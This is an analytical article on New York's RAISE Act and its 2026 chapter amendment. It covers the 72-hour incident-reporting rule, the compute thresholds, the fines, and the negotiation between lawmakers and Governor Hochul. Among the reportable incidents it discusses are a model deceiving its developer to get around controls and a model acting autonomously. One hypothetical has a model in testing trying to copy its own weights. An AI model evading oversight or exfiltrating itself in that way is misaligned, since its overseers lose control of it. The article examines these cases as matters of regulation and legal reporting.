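# New York's RAISE Act: how its AI incident reporting rules changed between the 2025 bill and the 2026 amendments

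## What the RAISE Act is and how New York amends a signed bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models, and forms Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. It requires the companies that build these models to publish certain information about them and to report any of a short list of serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the law, and the Legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the Legislature rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten text in March 2026. The new text, including the reporting duty, applies from 1 January 2027.

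Three texts have carried the name, and what is true of one is often false of the next. The introduced bill is the draft that Bores filed on 5 March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The passed bill is the version that both houses approved that June and Hochul signed in December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The amended act is the replacement that went through the Legislature in early 2026 as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and, in identical wording, as the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

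### What the law requires, and why quickly

The amended act sorts companies into two tiers, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model (explained below). Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a short factual report with each new model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. These firms must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

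The reportable event is a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds. The first is a death or injury that results from an outsider gaining access to a model's inner workings, and the second is a death or injury that results from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, where "catastrophic" means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth does not require anyone to be harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports go to DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates New York's banks and insurers.

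A state may want reports of such incidents within days because the developer will often be the only party that knows about them. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, and people outside a company would see no sign that a model had evaded monitoring on the company's own computers. In the findings that open the amended act, the Legislature wrote that authorities need prompt notice of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and that reports let the government keep watch as advanced capabilities emerge. It also found that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information.

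These findings support fast reporting in general, but they don't explain why the limit should be 72 hours rather than, say, a week. Industry pressed for as many as 15 days, closer to California's rule, according to the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Under the amended act, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

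### Frontier models and training compute

The AI models at issue consist largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model. They feed it data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Each step consists of simple arithmetic operations on pairs of numbers, mostly multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations.

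The amended act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to perform that many. Developers reach such totals in months by running many thousands of specialised chips at once.

The amended act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An enormous model that only forecasts the weather would presumably fall outside the law. The count includes later training as well as the original run. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

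Compute measures the work that went into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the law can cover a company that has only begun to train. A smaller model can sometimes gain much of a larger one's ability through knowledge distillation, which means training it with the help of the larger model or its output. The passed bill covered distilled models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. For other frontier models, it required more than $100 million in computing costs in addition to the 10^26 operations. The amended act dropped both cost tests and the distillation clause, so a distilled model that stays under 10^26 operations is no longer a frontier model, however capable it is.

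### From passage to the governor's signature

A New York bill must pass the Senate and the Assembly in identical form. The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that a bill gets a new letter each time its sponsor amends it, so the first amended version is print A and the second is print B. The RAISE Act passed as S6953-B, the third version of the Senate's text. The bill-tracking service PRIA dates print B to 9 June 2025 in its record *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 three days later, and the Assembly substituted the Senate bill for its own and passed it the same day.

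Every bill that passes both houses must then be delivered to the governor under Article IV of the state constitution, which appears on the Senate's website as *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014). The constitution sets no deadline for delivery, and in practice the governor decides when it happens. *The Bill Passed*, by the advocacy group Reinvent Albany, explains why. The Legislature passed 1,007 bills in 2022 and 839 in 2023, far too many for the governor's staff to review at once, so the Legislature and the governor long ago agreed informally that the governor would call up small batches. Senate rules set a 45-day limit for bills that started there, but the sponsor can ask the Senate to hold the bill, and sponsors typically do. Contentious bills tend to be delivered last. The RAISE Act was delivered on 9 December 2025, 180 days after it passed.

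Once a bill is delivered to the governor, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by returning it with objections. Two-thirds of the members of each house can override a veto. If the governor does nothing in that time, the bill becomes law without a signature. After the Legislature has finally adjourned, the governor instead has 30 days, and a bill left unsigned at the end of them does not become law, which is known as a pocket veto.

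Sources disagree about which rule governed the RAISE Act. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, wrote that inaction by the end of the year would have meant a pocket veto. Reinvent Albany's account suggests otherwise. The group found that the Legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s and that, in practice, everyone treats 21 December as the cut-off. A bill delivered by then gets the ten-day rule, while a later one gets 30 days and a possible pocket veto. The group does not claim to be the final authority, and it found no recent case of a bill becoming law because the governor did not act. Still, it worked from historical records, and its reading fits the constitution's wording better.

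On that reading, Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill. If she had done neither, the Legislature's text would have become law with no promise of changes. She signed the bill on 19 December.

### The approval memorandum and the chapter amendment

A governor who signs a bill may attach an approval memorandum explaining why. The memorandum goes into the "bill jacket", a file on the law's history that lawyers and researchers consult later. Each signed bill also receives a chapter number, in order of signing within the year. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, became Chapter 699 of that year's laws, with Approval Memorandum 76.

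In that memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the Legislature to change it. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that her signature depended on that agreement. New York carries out such agreements through a chapter amendment, a second bill that the Legislature agrees to pass in exchange for the governor's signature on the first.

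Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) illustrates the process with an invented example. The Legislature votes to cut the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want the bad press of a veto, so she offers to sign it if lawmakers pass another bill in the coming session that sets the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 once she signs the first bill and becomes $12,000 only when she signs the second.

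The governor, the leaders of the two houses, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate these deals in private. The public sees the full wording only when someone introduces the second bill, which has its own number and usually passes between January and March. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, only a handshake agreement binds the parties. In 2023 the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed, but it also knew of no governor who had signed one requested by a predecessor.

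Some chapter amendments correct a mistaken cross-reference or change a number. For example, lawmakers voted in 2022 to let the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 in advance, and the chapter amendment raised the threshold to $125,000. The RAISE Act's chapter amendment is far more extensive. Its second section repeals all of Article 44-B and replaces it with a new Article 44-B. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes this as "essentially rewriting the measure using a California law as the base".

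### The signed text and the law that will apply

Until the governor signs the chapter amendment, the original text is the law. This usually matters little, because the governor signs the amendment before the original takes effect. But the RAISE Act as passed was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so on paper the passed bill was in force for eight days. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the original as in force from 19 March. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright had given the same date in advance, in an article summarised by PYMNTS.

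The amended act closed the gap indirectly. One section, which took effect at once, changed the start date of the 2025 law to 1 January 2027. The repeal of the old article and the addition of the new one take effect when the 2025 law does, so both now happen on that date.

Contemporary accounts often mix the bill passed in June with the agreed rewrite. Four days after the December signing, Berman and Oberfield gave the rewrite's fines together with the June bill's 90-day start date. Andrews described the rewrite as the text Hochul had approved, although Hochul had signed the June bill. PRIA's page on the June bill, which it marks "Became Law", still summarises fines that the amended act has replaced. An analysis in the National Law Review distinguished the statute "as literally enacted" from the agreed version that would govern compliance, and analysed the agreed version.

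The dates below come from the bills and PRIA, except those of the 2026 votes and signing, which come from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces S6953 in the Senate |
| 3 and 9 June 2025 | The Senate bill goes through two rounds of amendment (prints A and B) |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass S6953-B, the passed bill |
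| 9 December 2025 | The Legislature delivers it to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it as Chapter 699 of 2025 |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces the chapter amendment, S8828 |
| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S8828 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| 19 March 2026 | The passed bill reaches its original start date |
| 20 March 2026 | The Legislature delivers S8828 to the governor |
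| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as Chapter 96 of 2026, the amended act |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended act begins to apply |

Under all three texts, a developer has 72 hours to report. The amended act requires reports of fewer events than the passed bill did, and most of them are more serious. It also lowers the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Reports will go to the new office in DFS instead of the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

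## The bill the Legislature passed in June 2025

Every draft of the RAISE Act included the 72-hour reporting limit, but most of the provisions around it changed. The introduced bill, which the New York State Senate printed on 27 March 2025, required a large developer to report each safety incident to the state attorney general and no other body.

The introduced bill also gave the attorney general two ways to learn of incidents that a company did not report. One was a yearly audit, in which a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance and give the auditor unredacted company documents. The audit report would describe the steps the company had taken to comply, list any breaches, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real power. The company would publish a redacted version of the report and show the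 attorney general the full version on request. Since the audit covered the duty to report incidents, an auditor could have found an incident that the company had wrongly failed to report.

The bill also barred large developers from preventing or punishing an employee's disclosures to the company or the attorney general, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The protection applied even if the company was obeying the law. It extended to corporate officers, and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

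### Two rounds of amendment

The Assembly issued its print A on 16 May, according to the legislative tracker Open States' *A 6453* (2025), more than two weeks before the Senate issued its own. Both houses issued print B on 9 June, three days before they voted.

In the New York State Senate's copy of the bill, Print A sent incident reports to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The attorney general could still see them on request and remained the only official who could sue. The change makes sense if reports are mainly meant to help the state prepare for an emergency. Print B then sent reports to both offices. That edit left the attorney general listed twice in a nearby clause on access to safety plans.

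| | Introduced bill | Print A | Print B (the passed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Homeland security division, with access for the attorney general on request | Both |
| Is critical harm reportable in itself? | No | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for employees who disclose risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety plan due before a company trains the model that would make it a large developer | Yes, published and sent to the state | Yes, sent to the state only | No |
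| Distilled models that count as frontier models | All | All | Those with over $5 million in computing costs |
| Human involvement allowed when a model's own conduct causes critical harm | "Limited" | "Limited" | None that is "meaningful" |

The amendments also replaced fines based on a company's computing costs with fixed maximums, and limited the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Print B deleted a rule that would have let courts disregard a corporate structure built to avoid liability.

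The audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Within days of the vote, however, a California working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits in its final report. Bores told MultiState that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct as the employee protections. The effect of deleting those protections therefore depends on how far the Labor Law protects people such as an unpaid adviser who reports a danger at a company that has broken no law.

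Print B mainly added "a known incidence of critical harm" to the list of reportable incidents. The earlier prints covered only the four kinds of incident described below. Suppose a paying customer had used a model to help build a chemical weapon and had carried out an attack with it. Suppose also that the model had worked as designed, nothing had been stolen and no control had failed. Under the earlier wording, the developer could have argued that the attack fitted none of the four kinds, unless the customer's purpose made the use "unauthorized". Under print B, the developer had to report the attack once it knew that the attack met the definition of critical harm.

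### Who had to report

The duty fell on large developers, which the New York State Senate's print B defined as people or companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Accredited universities were exempt for their academic research. If a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a model, the buyer took over its duties.

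The spending test mattered for companies that had only distilled other companies' models. Any company that had trained a frontier model in the ordinary way had already passed the test, because such a model by definition cost more than $100 million in computing. If a company spent $20 million distilling a rival's frontier model, the result would also be a frontier model, but the company would not be a large developer until its total passed $100 million. MultiState noted that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a model by distilling ChatGPT.

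Print B required developers to value computing at the average published price of renting it from American cloud providers when training began, so a company that owned its chips could not use its own lower costs to stay below the threshold. It also counted only the final training run. If a company spent $40 million on abandoned attempts and $90 million on the run that produced the model, only the $90 million counted, and the model fell below the threshold.

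MultiState expected the bill to cover a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It also expected the bill to set a national standard in practice, because a model only had to operate partly in New York to be covered.

### The 72-hour clock and the contents of a report

The reporting period began when the developer learned of the safety incident or learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Without the second condition, a company could have delayed its report by delaying its investigation.

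Suppose an engineer finds records at 9 a.m. on a Monday showing that someone has copied a model's weights to an unknown server, and investigators confirm the theft on Friday. If Monday's records were enough to support a reasonable belief that the theft had occurred, the report was due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, a day before the investigators confirmed it.

The bill did not specify whose knowledge counted as the company's, so a developer and the attorney general could disagree about whether the reporting period began when an engineer learned of an incident or when an executive heard about it two days later. It also did not provide for a preliminary report followed by a fuller one.

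A report had to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified as a safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. A developer did not have to identify the cause or explain its response, and probably could not have been expected to within three days. The reasons were harder to give because a company would usually have to tell the attorney general, who could sue it, that it had evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous losses. The bill also prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in these reports.

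### Which incidents counted

Apart from critical harm itself, an event had to pass two tests. It had to be one of these four kinds of incident:

- a frontier model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls, including controls on who can modify the model;
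- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

It also had to happen in a way that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

The bill relied almost entirely on the evidence test to separate serious incidents from minor ones, because the list alone would have covered many trivial events. A coding assistant that deletes a file without being asked has acted other than at the request of a user, and someone who logs in with a colleague's password has made unauthorized use of the model. Neither event would have been reportable, because neither is evidence that a hundred people are now more likely to die.

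That test was loose. The bill did not define "demonstrable" or require the increase in risk to be large, so on a literal reading even a very small increase would meet the test. For example, a user might trick a model into answering questions about a dangerous virus, despite safeguards that should have blocked the answers. The risk would hardly change if the answers only repeated a textbook, but it would rise if they solved a problem that amateurs usually can't. Many real cases would fall between these two, and two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

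The bill also had no exception for tests. To find problems before release, developers put models in situations designed to elicit misbehavior. If a model in such a test tried to copy its own weights to another computer, the attempt could count as autonomous behavior that no user had requested, and it might well be evidence of increased risk. A developer that tested its models thoroughly could therefore have had more to report than one that did not.

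### Critical harm

The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come about through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, along with soliciting or aiding them.

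This left out some very large disasters. If a criminal directed a model step by step to steal $2 billion from banks, the theft would not count as a critical harm, because it involved no such weapon and a human was in charge throughout. It could count if the model carried out the theft on its own.

A separate rule dealt with harm that another person inflicts, such as a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon. The introduced bill held the developer responsible if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict the harm. The passed bill replaced this with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

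1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the conduct.

The second condition is hard to meet. A developer could argue that any particular attack was possible but not probable, even though anyone can foresee that somebody may try to misuse a widely available model.

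The rule also affected reporting, because a safety incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm as the bill defined it. If a model was stolen, its developer might have argued that any later attack would be the thief's doing and so would not count as critical harm. That argument looks weak where the model could help to make weapons, because someone who steals such a model is much more likely to misuse it than an ordinary customer, and better security might have prevented the theft. But the company's lawyers would have had only 72 hours to work through the question.

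### A reportable incident in which nobody is hurt

Suppose a developer tests a new model before adding safeguards and finds that it gives beginners effective help in producing a deadly virus. The developer adds safeguards that make the model refuse such requests. A thief then copies the weights. The thief can retrain the copy to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the copy's use or switch it off.

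The developer would have had to report this theft of model weights because the test results and the records of the copying together provide evidence that an attack with more than 100 victims has become more likely. This is true even though nobody is hurt on the day of the theft and the thief may never use the copy. If the thief had taken a model that gave no useful help in the tests, the developer would have had a reasonable case for not reporting.

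Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, gave two examples of reportable incidents: a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model, and a model "behaving in a dangerous way". The press release also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The test results in the example above therefore went only slightly beyond what a developer had already published.

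### The ban on deploying dangerous models

The passed bill did not let a large developer deploy a frontier model when this would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was in the introduced bill and went through both rounds of amendment unchanged, but the 2026 rewrite removed it.

Under the bill, deploying a model included using it as well as making it available to others, with exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. A company that kept a new model to itself but used it to run part of its business would have been deploying it. Before any deployment, the developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

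No state office had to approve a model in advance. The developer first judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could go to court afterwards for a fine or an order to stop. The ban applied to a model that would create an unreasonable risk whatever the developer believed, so a developer that sincerely thought its model was safe could still have broken the law. MultiState described the ban as applying to a model that the developer itself determined would create such a risk, but the text did not include that limit.

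A report had to explain why an incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have used that explanation to argue that continuing to offer the model violated the ban. This would have made the reports more useful to the state, but it would also have given companies a reason to interpret "demonstrable evidence" narrowly.

### The votes and the case for the bill

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025, with Senator Cooney opposed, according to the stenographic record (New York State Senate, *Regular Session*, 2025).

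Explaining his vote on the Senate floor, Gounardes focused on safety plans. He said no law required AI companies to have one, and the bill would be the first in the country to do so. He cited a *New York Times* article published the week before by the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate. According to Gounardes, the chief executive asked government to require safety plans because the companies did not fully understand what they were building. Gounardes also told senators that the technology was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. This was a stronger claim than the one in his press release that day, which cited evidence that a model could help people who were already experts.

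According to the press release, many large developers had promised to write safety plans but were free to abandon those promises, and a legal duty would mean that no company gained by cutting corners. In a statement quoted in MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said New York was about to "require basic guardrails for AI safety".

In the Assembly, Bores answered questions for about 90 minutes. Assemblymember Jacob Blumencranz asked about the threshold of 100 casualties, under which an AI system that brought down a plane would cause critical harm if the plane carried 110 passengers but not if it carried 87. "We had to draw the line somewhere," Bores replied. He said that existing law already dealt with liability after the fact, and that the bill concerned the extreme cases that developers should plan and test for.

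His answer fits the duties to plan and test better than it fits the duty to report. If a developer's model had brought down a plane on its own, killing 87 people, the developer would have strong evidence that the model could bring down a plane carrying more people. The developer would probably have had to report the crash as a safety incident, even though too few people died for it to count as critical harm.

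Other members asked whether the bill might apply to ordinary software. Brian Maher gave the example of a spreadsheet that sorts names alphabetically and so, in theory, disadvantages an ethnic group. Bores answered that a spreadsheet was not a frontier model, that the bill had no provisions on discrimination, and that it gave individuals no new right to sue.

### Industry's objections

The AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of developers, academics and nonprofits that work on open-source AI, had urged legislative leaders on 10 June to stop the bill. Open-source developers publish their models for others to download and modify. The group objected mainly that the bill was too broad. It said developers would have to assess and reduce risks from "an indefinite range of downstream uses", and would be held responsible based on "untested concepts" such as whether they could reasonably have foreseen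 and prevented a harmful use. The group predicted that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open-source models in New York.

The letter overstated some of this. The test of foreseeability and prevention had entered the bill only the day before, in print B, and it protected developers more than the wording it replaced. The letter also claimed that the bill made developers liable for downstream harms, but the bill's fines were for breaching its own duties, and it gave victims no new right to sue.

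The objection is stronger against the deployment ban. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model if people begin to misuse it, as a company running it on its own computers can, so it would have had to judge every foreseeable use correctly before release. The reporting duty was easier to meet because the deadline depended on what a developer learned, and a developer that couldn't see how strangers used its model would often have had nothing to report.

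The AI Alliance also called the computing threshold arbitrary, since smaller and more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. The distillation clause partly addressed this objection by covering some smaller models, but it did not cover an efficient model that a company had trained independently with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Bores repeatedly cited an opponent's estimate that complying with the bill would require one full-time employee. The figure appears to come from a memo by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the bill. Because it came from an outside analyst rather than a developer, it is weak evidence of what companies expected to spend. It does suggest that opponents objected more to legal uncertainty than to paperwork, although the AI Alliance also complained of "a reporting and compliance bureaucracy."

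The 72-hour limit drew less attention at this stage. The AI Alliance did not mention it in its letter, and MultiState compared it to the deadlines companies already face for reporting data breaches. That comparison only partly supports the sponsors, because a company that loses customer records usually knows what kind of event it is dealing with. Under the passed bill, an AI developer would have had to decide within the same 72 hours whether an event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

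## The negotiation with Governor Hochul and the two signings

After the June vote, opponents of the RAISE Act turned their attention to Governor Hochul. In the New York State Senate's press release on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors claimed that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists "spent millions attempting to kill or water down its safety requirements". They did not itemize the spending, so this is more a campaign claim than an accounting.

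Some of the opposition came from outside the industry. In *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the ban on deploying dangerous models. It argued that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk", and that legislators would have little say as safety standards evolved.

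California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September, which gave opponents of New York's bill a new argument. They had mostly argued that the bill was a bad one, but now they could ask for the same rules as California. Lobbyists told New York officials that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That autumn, MultiState (2025) pointed out that Hochul could ask for amendments to bring the two laws closer together, which would help answer the complaint that states were creating a "patchwork".

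In November the dispute spread to electoral politics. A super PAC called Leading the Future made Bores, who was running for Congress, its first target in the 2026 midterm elections, according to a CNBC report cited by Andrews. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. This one's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Legislature had already passed Bores's bill, so the campaign was probably meant at least as much for lawmakers elsewhere who were considering similar bills.

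### The governor's proposal and the December deal

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53, City & State reported. She treated this as her best offer, but lawmakers would not accept so much weakening, and the talks stalled for a time. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she did not get the Californian text. City & State does not mention a veto threat, so that detail is less certain than the proposal.

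Hochul and the bill's sponsors both had reasons to settle. If she did nothing, the June text would probably become law unchanged, and if she vetoed it, the sponsors would have to override her or start again in January. In a statement quoted by Axios, Bores said that he, Gounardes and Hochul had negotiated successfully in the week of the signing. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deal came eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

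The table compares the passed bill with Hochul's opening proposal and the agreed text. Reporters described only some terms of her proposal, so the table takes the rest from SB 53, which she had copied almost word for word.

| | Passed bill | Hochul's opening position | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Knowledge of an incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | A definite incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
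| Reportable events | Critical harm, and events that show an increased risk of it | California's four categories | California's four categories |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
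| Safety plan | Protocol with its own list of contents | The developer's "approach" to listed topics | How the developer "handles" listed topics, "in detail" |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for each | $1 million and $3 million |

The lawmakers' clearest success was on the deadline. Suppose a company finds strong evidence on 1 March that a model has deceived it to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and confirms this on 20 March. Under Hochul's proposal, as City & State described it, the company could have waited until 4 April to report, but the deal requires a report by 4 March.

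They also won the new office in DFS, which can write rules and charges developers for its costs. The benefit of changing "approach" to "handles" is harder to judge, because it depends largely on how strictly the new office interprets the wording. A company could describe its approach to securing model weights in a paragraph of general principles, but it would have more trouble describing in detail how it handles that security without naming specific measures.

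Hochul won most of the rest, including the definition of a reportable event. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes reports that she had preferred a flat $1 million fine. The two sides settled on that amount for a first violation and a tenth of the Legislature's figure for later ones.

### What Approval Memorandum 76 promised

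In the memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection was partly justified, because the passed bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or "demonstrable evidence", although a company could have faced a $10 million fine for misjudging either. The amended act is more specific about safety plans and lists ten topics that a plan must cover. But the objection does not explain the whole deal, which also reduced the bill's fines and removed its $5 million threshold for distilled models, even though both provisions were already specific.

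The memorandum described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications". As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, Hochul named four:

- Developers would publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.
- When someone unconnected with the developer had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what it knew.
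- A new office would receive the reports.

The passed bill already required a published safety plan and a report within 72 hours, so the first two items on Hochul's list mostly changed the contents of existing duties. The list left out the lower fines, the revenue test and the end of the deployment ban. The word "including" before the list allowed for other changes, but a reader of the memorandum alone would not have guessed that the second bill would repeal the entire article.

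The memorandum also differs from the text that followed it, because Hochul tied the 72-hour deadline only to a developer's determination that an incident had occurred. The sponsors' press release of the same day described a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that one has occurred. The amended act includes both triggers.

The other difference concerns modified models. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a stranger retrains the model, and a third person uses the result in an attack. The developer may know almost nothing about what the stranger did. Hochul's memorandum would let the developer say so in its report, but the amended act has no such provision. This probably matters little in practice, because the act doesn't prevent a developer from describing the limits of its knowledge, and a developer that learns more later may file an amended report.

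Berman and Oberfield thought this part of the memorandum would let companies reduce their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what others did. Hochul wrote only about what a report may contain, but a separate clause of the amended act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

### Reactions to the deal

The negotiators all claimed the deal as a victory. Hochul said that New York and California now had "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Bores said that the sponsors had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". He also told City & State that, contrary to what some in the industry had claimed, they had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country".

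Berman and Oberfield disagreed, writing four days after the signing that the law "does not advance substantively further than" California's and calling its fines modest. They give too little weight to the reporting deadline, which is a fifth as long as California's, and to the new office's power to write rules. Gounardes's claim also has a weakness, because California protects employees of AI developers who disclose catastrophic risks and the RAISE Act has no equivalent section. Which law is stronger overall depends on whether a state is more likely to learn of a problem from a company's prompt report or from one of its employees.

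OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the two states' laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". The companies made these statements after Hochul had secured her changes, so they are poor evidence of what either company thought of the June text. OpenAI's support also contrasts with its president's backing for the super PAC that was campaigning against the bill's sponsor, though Brockman's political spending is not the company's. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) described the industry as a whole as opposing the bill.

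Some advocates of regulation welcomed the law and wanted more. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that the New York and California laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation".

### Was the bill "watered down"?

City & State's headline called the result "watered down". Testing that claim means comparing the amended act with the bill that passed in June, and some accounts use the wrong baseline. Cooley lists yearly audits and employee protections among the provisions the 2026 rewrite removed, but both were gone before the June vote.

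Measured against the right baseline, the verdict is correct for the provisions that would have constrained companies most. The law no longer bans deployment, its maximum fines are 90 percent lower, and it no longer covers distilled models below the computing threshold. The reporting duty also excludes a large class of events, because the theft of a dangerous model's weights is now reportable as a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

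City & State overstated two of the losses, however. It reported that the sponsors had wanted computing costs, not revenue, to determine which companies the law would cover, since many AI companies have raised billions of dollars but earn little, and that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. But low revenue does not exempt a company from the whole amended act. For example, a start-up that spent $400 million training a frontier model and earned $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the passed bill, with every duty in the law. Under the amended act, it would not have to publish a safety plan, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model.

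City & State also wrote that, in place of the deployment ban, developers would only have to give a warning in their safety plans. The final text requires somewhat more. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and comply with its own plan. If the company commits in its plan not to release a model that gives effective help with biological weapons, releasing one would break the law. The weakness is that the company writes the plan and can change the commitment as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

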